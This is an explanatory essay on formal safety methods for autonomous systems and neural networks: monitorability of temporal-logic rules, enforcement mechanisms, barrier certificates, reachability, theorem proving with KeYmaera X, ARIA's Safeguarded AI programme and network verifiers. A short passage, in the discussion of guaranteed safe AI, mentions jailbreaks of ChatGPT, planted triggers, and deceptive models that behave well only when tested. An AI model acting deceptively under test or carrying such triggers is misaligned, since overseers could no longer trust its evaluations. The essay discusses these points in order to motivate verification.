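A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, and a liveness property if every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "still until cleared" combines "the cart never moves before clearance" with "clearance eventually comes". A monitor can detect a violation of the safety part as soon as the cart moves, but it can never detect a violation of the liveness part, because clearance might still come at the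 next step.

A monitor can at least confirm the liveness part when clearance arrives. No finite trace can confirm or refute some other requirements, such as "the cart always eventually returns to its charger". After any finite trace, the cart might keep returning forever or never return again. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an "ugly prefix" if no further observation can produce a verdict, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

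Engineers often write formulas whose monitors can never reach a verdict. Bauer and colleagues tried to generate monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a collection of specifications for real systems, and 43 of the monitors could only ever report "inconclusive". The cart's braking rule has the same problem without a deadline. The cart can always brake later, so the formula has no bad prefix, and it might fail to brake after a future warning, so the formula has no good prefix either. Adding the 0.4 s limit makes the rule a safety property, because a trace is then a bad prefix if no reading from the warning to 0.4 s after it shows braking.

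Another repair, besides adding a deadline, is to state the requirement in terms of the past. Temporal logic has operators for this, such as "once *p*", which means that *p* held at this step or an earlier one. The clearance rule then becomes "always (moving → once cleared)", which a monitor can check at each step from what it has already recorded. This version no longer requires that clearance eventually come, which is probably what whoever wrote the rule wanted. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018), properties of the past or current state are always monitorable.

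They propose grading violations. In their version of LTL, "always *p*" has five possible values: *p* holds at every step, at all but finitely many steps, infinitely often while also failing infinitely often, only finitely often, or never. Their example is a drone that must stay stable for its whole mission but wobbles during take-off in bad weather. An ordinary monitor reports a violation and gives no further information for the rest of the flight. Theirs reports a partial violation, then also reports partial satisfaction once the drone steadies. All the formulas that Bauer and colleagues had tested are monitorable under the new definition, which is easier to meet because a partial verdict counts. The monitor still cannot determine from any finite trace whether the drone will remain stable or keep losing and regaining stability.

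Some rules are worth monitoring even though they are not safety properties. One example is "either the cart waits or loads until it departs, or it waits forever". A cart that loads forever violates this rule without ever producing a bad prefix, so the rule is not a safety property. It is still monitorable because a verdict always remains possible. The rule is settled as true once the cart departs, and as false if the cart does anything other than wait or load before then. Bauer and colleagues use a formula of this form to show that the class of monitorable properties includes more than safety properties and properties for which every satisfying run has a good prefix.

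### What a mechanism can prevent

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analyses mechanisms that monitor a program and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism can use only the trace so far, and it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

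Mechanisms that work by halting the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property, because an execution in which someone has already waited too long is a bad prefix. Halting the program does not enforce the rule, because the clock keeps running and the person keeps waiting. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, halting the program could enforce it.

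*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, turns this observation into a general test. It divides events into those that the mechanism can block and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A mechanism can enforce a rule only if it can prevent every violation by blocking an event. For example, it can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure, because it can refuse logins. A rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units is not enforceable, because the mechanism cannot stop the deadline from passing.

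The cart's braking deadline has the same form as the delivery rule. The distance limit has a similar problem, because the cart's own motion breaks it. Halting the control program half a metre from the obstacle would leave the cart rolling.

| Requirement on the cart | Can a monitor detect a violation? | Can a mechanism prevent it just by blocking commands? |
|---|---|---|
| It never sets off without clearance | Yes | Yes, by blocking the command to set off |
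| It brakes within 0.4 s of a warning | Yes | No, the deadline passes anyway |
| The gap is always at least 0.5 m | Yes | No, a moving cart needs no command to keep moving |
| It eventually brakes after a warning | No | No |

Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem because it can issue a brake command itself. Basin and colleagues mention later enforcement models that likewise let a mechanism insert actions as well as suppress them. The engineer also has to restate the distance limit as a rule that the mechanism never passes on a command that could take the cart out of the safe set before the next cycle. Only the mechanism's own actions can violate this rule, so it can prevent every violation.

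### Requirements that compare runs

LTL and STL formulas are evaluated on one trace at a time, but some requirements, called hyperproperties, relate several traces. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines, and its route must not reveal a patient's diagnosis. The route reveals something only if the robot would have gone another way for a patient with a different illness, and the trace doesn't record that. Schneider argues that this is true of information flow in general, because whether one variable reveals information about another depends partly on the values it takes in other possible runs. Another hyperproperty is the requirement that a network give the same command for two nearly identical images.

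An engineer can sometimes guarantee the intended requirement by enforcing a stricter rule on each run separately. For example, if the robot never receives the diagnosis or anything that depends on it, its route cannot reveal the diagnosis. However, the stricter rule also forbids harmless runs, such as those in which the robot uses the diagnosis only to set the temperature of its storage box.

### Conditions on images

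Every STL formula in this section relies on a number that a sensor can supply, but no sensor supplies one for "the gripper is holding the cup". The usual solution is to train a classifier for each concept. This adds a component that can fail, and each new concept in a rule requires training another classifier.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses reference images instead. A trained network, called an encoder, turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Images of similar scenes tend to have embeddings that are close together. To define "the object is not in the gripper", an engineer supplies pictures of that situation. The condition counts as true when the current image's embedding is within a threshold distance of the nearest reference image's embedding. The temporal operators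 and the robustness calculation then work as before.

In one of the paper's examples, the formula is "always not in the gripper" and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin is positive in the first three frames and about −0.02 in the fourth, where the robot has grasped the object. These margins have no physical unit, so an engineer cannot tell from a robustness of 0.006 how many millimetres the gripper was from the object.

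Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, simulated robot arms and recordings of real robots. They measured precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the monitor detected). The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

For the car, the most safety-relevant condition was being too close to an obstacle. The monitor had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.69, so it missed about 6% of the frames in which the car was too close, and almost a third of its detections were false. On the simulated arms, the monitor's F1 score averaged 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two earlier methods that also use embeddings. Its score ranged from 0.961 on a pick-and-place task to 0.593 on sorting coloured blocks.

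On five recordings of real robots, the monitor averaged an F1 score of 0.813 and got the order of the steps right in four, while a vision-language model scored 0.390 and got the order right in two. The vision-language model is from 2024 and has only two billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would perform.

In a further test on real recordings, the monitor had to recognise when a robot had released an object. It found every release, but only 16% of its detections were correct, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The reported figures imply that the release condition was "true" in nearly every frame. The monitor still scored 100% for recognising that a grasp came before a release. That score does not reflect the false detections, because every recording contained a grasp followed by a release, so a detector stuck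 on "true" would also have scored 100%.

The threshold can be chosen to give a statistical guarantee. Kapoor and colleagues take a set of labelled runs and find the largest distance in each at which the condition actually held. They then set the threshold high enough to cover most of these distances. With 40 runs and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold would be the 37th smallest distance. In a new run, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising every frame in which the condition holds. This raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79 for the car reaching a goal, but made almost no difference for the obstacle.

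The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the labelled ones, so moving the camera or changing the lighting can void it. It also protects against only one kind of error. For a rule such as "never near the obstacle", a generous threshold is cautious because the monitor will rarely miss a dangerous frame. For "always not in the gripper", a generous threshold makes the monitor more likely to accept a frame in which the robot is holding the object, and so miss the violation.

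## Proving at design time that an invariant can be kept

A mechanism that enforces an invariant is useful only if it always succeeds, and engineers usually use induction to prove that it does. They show that the invariant holds when the system starts, and that if it holds at one reading, it also holds at the next. The invariant therefore holds at every reading, however long the system runs.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) divides such a proof into three parts: the invariant is true at the start, every cycle preserves it, and it implies the requirement. The cart's requirement is *d* ≥ 0.5 and its invariant is *d* ≥ 0.5 + *v*²/8. The operator ensures the first part by starting the cart inside the safe set. The third part holds because *v*²/8 is never negative. The second part, that every cycle preserves the invariant, remains to be proved.

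The requirement *d* ≥ 0.5 could not serve as the invariant, because a cart can satisfy it and still have too much momentum to stop in time. Logicians call an invariant inductive if every permitted step preserves it, and engineers often have to strengthen a requirement to get an inductive invariant. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, the requirement that a water tank must not overflow needs no strengthening, because the tank's valves act immediately.

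### The cart's rule for one more cycle

The mechanism needs to know when it can safely pass on any command at all for one more cycle. The worst command is full acceleration, since it gives both the longest travel and the highest final speed. RSS assumes the same worst case, so the required gap at 6 m/s is again 6.86 m: 1.24 m of travel during the cycle, 5.12 m to stop from the 6.4 m/s that the cart has reached, and 0.5 m of clearance. For any speed *v*, the rule is

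*d* ≥ 0.5 + 0.2*v* + 0.04 + (*v* + 0.4)²/8

If the gap satisfies this rule, the cart will still be in the safe set at the next reading, whatever the network does. If the gap doesn't satisfy it, the mechanism brakes fully, which keeps the margin constant, so a cart that was in the safe set stays there. This completes the second part of the proof. The cart also stays safe between readings, because the margin never grows while the cart rolls forward, so if it is positive at the end of a cycle, it was positive throughout.

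The proof treats the neural network as a black box, so it would hold even if a random number generator took the network's place. (The next section covers proofs about a network's own weights.) The proof does depend on the cycle time. If the mechanism might miss a reading, so that 0.4 s could pass between checks, the cart would need 8.84 m instead of 6.86 m.

The rule is also more cautious than necessary. In the run from the first section, the cart held 6 m/s from a gap of 6.6 m. The rule would brake at the first reading, although one more cycle at constant speed would have been safe. A mechanism that takes the proposed command into account can wait longer, because holding 6 m/s for one cycle requires a gap of only 6.2 m. Mitsch and Platzer's water tank has a rule of this kind, which limits the inflow to the remaining room divided by the cycle time. With 0.1 litres of room and a cycle of 0.2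 s, the controller may choose any inflow up to 0.5 litres per second.

A page of algebra is enough for the cart because its state has two numbers. Engineers have three general methods for harder systems.

### Barrier certificates

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004. A barrier certificate is a function *h* of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- *h* is at least zero in every state in which the system may start.
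- *h* is negative in every state that breaks the limit.
- *h* never decreases as the system moves.

If *h* starts at zero or above, it can then never become negative, so the system never breaks the limit. The engineer doesn't have to calculate any trajectories. Weaker versions of the third condition let *h* decrease while the system is inside the safe set, provided that *h* cannot drop below zero.

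For the cart under full braking, *h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/8 works. Its rate of change is −*v* − *va*/4, where *a* is the acceleration. Full braking means *a* = −4, so the two terms cancel and *h* stays constant. A later section describes how functions like this are used to correct commands while the system runs.

Sometimes the motion is partly random, for example because of gusts of wind, and no useful invariant holds with certainty. The stochastic form of the method bounds the probability of failure instead. The engineer looks for a function *B* that is never negative, is at least 1 in every forbidden state, is at most *p* at the start, and rises on average by at most *c* per cycle from any state. The probability of reaching a forbidden state within *N* cycles is then at most

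*p* + *cN*

This is because the average of *B* after *N* cycles is at most *p* + *cN*. A quantity that is never negative and averages 0.02 cannot reach 1 in more than 2% of runs. Ville's inequality extends this limit from runs where *B* reaches 1 at the last cycle to runs where it does so at any cycle.

Suppose *p* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.0001. Over 20 seconds, or 100 of the cart's cycles, the probability of failure is at most 2%. Over an hour, or 18,000 cycles, the bound is 1.81, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A useful bound for long operation requires a much smaller *c*, ideally zero.

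In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) distinguish probabilistic guarantees from robust ones, which cover every disturbance within stated limits. A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures even when all its assumptions are true. They consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner if failures are rare enough. It is riskier for a self-driving car, because many of the events that matter most for safety are too rare to affect the statistics much.

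Barrier certificates are hard to find. A common approach is to fix the form of the function, such as a polynomial of degree four, and let an optimisation program search for the coefficients. Such a polynomial has 15 coefficients when the system has two state variables and 1,820 when it has 12, which is roughly how many variables a simple model of a quadcopter needs. The amount of computation grows much faster than the number of coefficients. If the search fails, the engineer has learned little, since a function of another form might still work.

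Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the certificate. This is attractive because, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's plan from May 2026, checking such a certificate is far easier than finding it. Untrusted software can therefore do the search while a small trusted program does the checking. Some teams check a learned certificate only statistically, which gives a weaker guarantee that a later section covers.

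### Reachability analysis

Forward reachability analysis computes every state that a system could reach from its starting states and checks that none is forbidden. Backward reachability analysis starts from the forbidden states and finds every state from which the system cannot avoid entering one. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set.

The size of a safe set matters because small ones are easy to find but often useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit because they could not establish that merging was safe.

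The backward method gives each state a value, which is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The computation starts with the present margin *g*(*x*), which for the cart is *d* − 0.5, and then looks one step further ahead at a time:

*V*ₖ₊₁(*x*) = the smaller of *g*(*x*) and max over commands, min over disturbances, of *V*ₖ(next state)

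For the cart 3 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s, the best command is always full braking. The present margin is 2.5 m. Looking ahead lowers the value to 1.38 m at 0.2 s, 0.42 m at 0.4 s and −0.38 m at 0.6 s, so the state is outside the safe set. Once the values stop changing as the lookahead grows, the states with a value of zero or more form the largest safe set. With short enough steps, the cart's values converge to *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/8 wherever it is rolling forward, the same function as before.

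A computer usually stores these values on a grid. With 100 points for each state variable, the cart needs 10,000 values. A system with six variables needs a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. The quadcopter has 12 variables, so it needs 10²⁴ values, or 4 trillion terabytes, and the program has to update all of them repeatedly. Faster computers barely help, because each added variable multiplies the work by 100. In practice, grid methods become infeasible at around six variables.

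Every way around this has a drawback. Engineers can enclose the reachable states in simple shapes such as boxes, which scales much better, but the boxes also contain states that the system can't reach, and over many steps they may grow until they overlap the forbidden states. Engineers can also train a network to approximate the values, but its errors may put an unsafe state on the wrong side of zero. Hobbs and colleagues describe a third option for systems with a known backup manoeuvre, such as a car braking hard. The mechanism only has to check whether that manoeuvre would succeed from the current state. This avoids the grid, but it treats a state as unsafe if that manoeuvre fails, even if another would work.

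### Theorem proving with KeYmaera X

A theorem prover can work with symbols instead of the particular numbers that grids and optimisation programs use, so one proof covers every speed, braking rate and cycle time that satisfies the stated assumptions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for such proofs, differential dynamic logic, and a prover for it called KeYmaera X. Engineers have used the prover on ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

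The logic describes a system as a short program that mixes computer steps with differential equations. With *G* standing for the gap rule above, the cart's program is:

`((u := *; ?(−4 ≤ u ≤ 2 ∧ G) ∪ u := −4); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = u, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ 0.2})*`

The first part, `u := *`, sets the acceleration to any number, and the test after the question mark discards choices that break the rule. This is how the proof represents the neural network. The symbol `∪` means "or", and the alternative is full braking. The braces contain the physics, in which the gap shrinks at the cart's speed and the speed changes at the chosen rate, for at most 0.2 s. The final asterisk repeats the cycle any number of times.

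If *P* is the program, the claim to prove is

*d* ≥ 0.5 + *v*²/8 and *v* ≥ 0 → [*P*] *d* ≥ 0.5

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The engineer supplies the invariant, and the prover splits the claim into the three parts of the inductive argument. Other rules break up the program, so that to prove something about a program that does "this or that", the prover must prove it for each option separately. For simple motion, it can solve the differential equations. When the equations have no convenient solution, it can often show directly that the rates of change preserve the invariant, as in the calculation of *h* above.

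A prover also exposes missing assumptions. Platzer gives the example of the obvious-sounding claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The claim is false as first stated because it allows the ball to be thrown upwards. The proof succeeds only after somebody adds the assumption that the initial speed is zero, along with conditions on gravity and on how the ball bounces.

An error in the prover could make a false claim appear proved, so the developers of KeYmaera X have kept the core that every proof depends on to fewer than 2,000 lines of code. Other theorem provers have confirmed that the rules of the logic are sound. The search for a proof happens outside the core, where a mistake can waste time but cannot make a false claim pass. The exception is arithmetic, which KeYmaera X normally sends to outside programs, Mathematica or Z3, and it relies on their answers.

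Much of the difficulty also lies in that arithmetic. A computer can in principle decide any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, but in the worst case the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists". The human effort varies too. Among five earlier proofs whose sizes Mitsch and Platzer list, the water tank took 38 steps, a train control system 193 and a car's cruise control 969. A robot that avoids obstacles took 3,350 steps in 225 branches, and its equations of motion had no solution that the prover could use.

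### Checking that reality still fits the model

A proof in KeYmaera X applies only to the model. Platzer remarks that renaming the bouncing-ball proof file to "car" would not make any actual car safer. Similarly, the cart's proof does not apply on a wet track, where the brakes deliver 3 m/s² but the model assumes 4.

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer developed, generates runtime checks from the proved model. These checks test whether any run of the model could lead from the previous reading to the current one. Testing this directly would require solving differential equations while the system runs, so ModelPlex uses the theorem prover beforehand to reduce the test to a few comparisons between numbers and to prove that the reduction is correct. At runtime, the monitor only has to insert the readings. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study that applies these techniques to RSS, explains that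 a state that passes the check inherits the safety proof.

The controller monitor, one of three kinds of check, examines the network's proposed command before it takes effect. For the cart, the command must either satisfy the gap rule or be full braking. Otherwise, the mechanism substitutes full braking.

The model monitor checks consecutive readings against the physics model. After 0.2 s of full braking from 6 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 5.2 m/s. On the wet track the cart is still moving at 5.4 m/s, so the monitor can detect the problem within one cycle if its tolerance is below 0.2 m/s. This helps if the cart first brakes far from the obstacle, because it can then slow down early, but if it first brakes at the last moment, the monitor detects the weak brakes too late to do anything about them.

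The prediction monitor is meant to act before a deviation does harm. It checks whether the proposed command would keep the invariant until the next reading even if the motion differed from the model by a stated amount. If the motor might deliver 0.5 m/s² more than the network commands, the cart could be at 6.5 m/s after one cycle of full acceleration, and the required gap rises from 6.86 m to 7.03 m. Weak brakes affect the whole stop, not just one cycle, so the engineer has to redo the proof with the lower braking rate, which raises the required gap to 8.57 m.

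Someone still has to specify how large the deviation can be. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible without such a limit, because a system could leave the safe set and do damage between two readings. They also recommend treating frequent alarms from the model monitor as evidence that the model needs revision. For example, the proof for the bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so a real ball fails the check.

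Later work has closed some of the remaining gaps between the proof and the machine. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the checks to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state. Another gap is that the proofs use exact real numbers, while computers round. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of proofs from the model down to machine code, and tested the resulting controller and monitors on a commercially available robot. The proofs still depend on the physical environment matching the model, which the monitors check at runtime.

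### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from carts and aircraft to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the cart, the three components are the equations of motion, the 0.5 m limit and the inductive proof.

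The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. The specification can be very broad, for example that the AI never does anything that might plausibly injure a person. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally and suggest using several specifications at once where no single one is adequate.

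Their case for the proposal begins with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An attacker could also plant a trigger in a model, and the trigger would be practically impossible to find without knowing what to look for. A deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory helped to reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

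The main objection is that nobody can make the world model accurate enough. The cart's model has two variables and still fails on a wet track. A model for an AI that advises governments or designs medicines would have to predict how people, markets and living cells behave. Mitsch and Platzer, who favour formal proof, accept that any model deviates from the real world and that the guarantee no longer holds when the deviation matters.

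*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and the execution of commands. A model can also predict almost everything correctly except the few situations that cause harm. An AI that searches for plans with a safety proof makes this worse, since the search may favour plans that appear safe only because of a mistake in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because they expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, but the same argument counts against any world model built from past data.

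One reply is that the model can be conservative instead of accurate. The cart's proof covers every command the network could give, so it doesn't depend on predicting the network. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want the world model to include more possibilities than can really occur, where feasible, and to represent uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. This works well for the cart, which loses the use of a few metres of track. But for an AI that gives medical advice, a model that allows for every possible reaction by the patient would probably rule out all useful advice.

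Hsu and colleagues reply to a related objection, that formal guarantees promise "absolute safety". They consider this a misunderstanding, because a guarantee covers only a stated kind of failure under stated operating conditions. An engineer can therefore restrict the system until the model is good enough. This makes the guarantee credible, but it moves the proposal from general AI towards a collection of narrow systems.

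Another reply, from ModelPlex, is to monitor the model during operation. Ammann's plan includes such monitoring as an additional layer of defence. Monitoring works best when deviations from the model show up quickly and the system has a safe fallback, such as the cart's brakes. Many actions of a general AI meet neither condition. Nobody can take back a published document, and the harm from bad advice may take years to appear.

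A more ambitious idea is for the AI to learn a model whose errors can be measured. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. It cites earlier results in which researchers measured the error that the simplification introduces. The proposal is still mostly a research plan, and Zheng and colleagues list the fidelity of such simplifications among the open problems. The error may also be much larger in new conditions than in the familiar ones where it was measured.

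The objection therefore seems strongest against the original ambition to cover general AI acting in the open world, and weakest against systems with well-understood physics and a reliable fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues can fairly answer that testing depends on a model too. Inferring from a million safe miles that the next million will be safe assumes that the roads and other drivers will stay the same. Writing that assumption down lets other people challenge it, although it does not make it true.

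### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Such a demonstration would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

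In November 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning part, which was meant to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple's reason, given in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of these abilities anyway. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part went to software tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

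The programme then turned from physical systems to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, although the first-round projects will run to completion. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

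ARIA explains the change by the urgency of AI-assisted hacking and the faster feedback that software offers. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. The choice also avoids much of the objection about world models, because a program's source code already describes precisely what the program should do when it runs, while no equally precise description exists for a wet track. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be good evidence that AI can make proofs practical at scale, but only weak evidence that anyone can model the open world.

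### What machine-written proofs change

Proofs have always taken a lot of work, and the amount has tended to grow quickly with the size of the system. AI can now do much of this work. A small checker verifies each proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple adds that a proof is harder to fake than a good test score, because it has to cover every case, not just those in the test.

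If a program could produce the robot's 3,350 proof steps overnight, a team could redo the proof after every design change. AI could also suggest the invariants that automatic provers get stuck on. Models may also become more accurate, because Mitsch and Platzer note that engineers often simplify the physics to make a proof manageable. With easier proofs, they could include slopes, worn brakes and delayed commands in the cart's model.

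But no proof can establish that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² or that 0.5 m is the right distance. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The risk grows if the same AI also writes those, because contradictory assumptions make a proof vacuous. If one assumption is that the cart starts at rest and another is that it starts at more than 1 m/s, the checker will correctly accept a proof that such a cart never hits anything. The contradiction is obvious here, but a reviewer could easily miss it in a model with thousands of assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in machine-written specifications.

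## Verifying the neural network itself

The cart's safety proof holds whatever the network does, because the mechanism can always brake instead. The proof does not show whether the network drives well or needs correcting every few seconds. To find out, engineers can analyse the network's weights. They choose a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region.

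Suppose the cart's network takes the gap and the speed as inputs. A useful condition is that the network commands full braking whenever the gap is from 5 to 6.6 m and the speed is from 5.9 to 6 m/s. The gap rule from the previous section requires full braking throughout this region, so a network that meets the condition never needs correcting there. A test can try a million pairs of gap and speed, but infinitely many remain untested. The verifier instead searches for a pair that breaks the condition. It either finds one, proves that none exists or runs out of time.

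### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft computers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speed of each aircraft. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

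One requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The formal version defines "directly ahead" as 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and it also sets ranges for the heading and speeds. Katz and colleagues proved this requirement for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing. Other requirements took longer or were not proved.

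| Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Other aircraft far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
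| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after a "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network.

The neurons make a network difficult to verify. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies the ReLU function, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. If the sign of the sum is known, the neuron reduces to a linear equation. Otherwise, the verifier has to consider both signs.

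Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) search for numbers that satisfy a logical combination of equations and inequalities, so they can in principle handle such cases. Katz and colleagues tested four general-purpose SMT solvers on eight simple questions about the networks, with a four-hour limit per question. Two solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Reluplex, an SMT solver built for ReLU networks, solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. It temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same neuron several times.

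### Bound propagation on a toy network

The best verifiers today rely on bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Take a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(*x*). The output is their difference:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

The output is always 0, but a verifier has to derive this from the weights, and in a real network such a cancellation would be hard to spot.

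Interval arithmetic records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, which here are 0 and 1 for both. It does not account for their shared input, so it allows one neuron to be 1 while the other is 0. The resulting upper bound on *y* is 1.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to *x* by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is (*x* + 1)/2, which joins the ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line can be *kx* for any slope *k* from 0 to 1. To bound *y* from above, the verifier uses the upper line for the neuron that it adds and the lower line for the one that it subtracts:

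*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − *kx* = 1/2 + (1/2 − *k*)*x*

With *k* = 0 or *k* = 1, the right-hand side can reach 1. With *k* = 1/2, *x* cancels and the bound is 1/2. No other pair of lines gives a tighter bound, because at *x* = 0 the upper line is at least 1/2 and the lower line is at most 0.

Splitting on the sign of *x* removes the remaining error. If *x* is positive, both neurons equal *x*, so *y* = *x* − *x* = 0. If *x* is negative or zero, both neurons are 0, and so is *y*. Proving that *y* stays below 0.1 requires this split, but proving that it stays below 0.6 does not. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound.

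One split was enough here because the two neurons always have the same sign. In general, every neuron with an undecided sign doubles the number of cases. Ten such neurons give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn a well-known hard logic puzzle into a question about a network. No method is therefore likely to be fast on every network.

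Most practical questions are much easier than the worst case because each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, which often determines their signs too. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often determined the signs of all the rest. The 42 proofs for an aircraft straight ahead took about 52,000 splits in total.

### What current verifiers can solve

Results from the annual competition show how far the tools have come. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams in the contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 3,373 questions in the main track, about networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. These were the four leading tools:

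| Tool | Questions solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Answers marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear relaxation on graphics processors, and it adjusts slopes like *k* automatically. Two researchers created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Three of the tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the 116-second limit for each. Reluplex had failed to answer some of them, although faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

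The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for two image networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The two smaller networks were transformers, the type used in language models. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function than ReLU networks. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed the easy properties.

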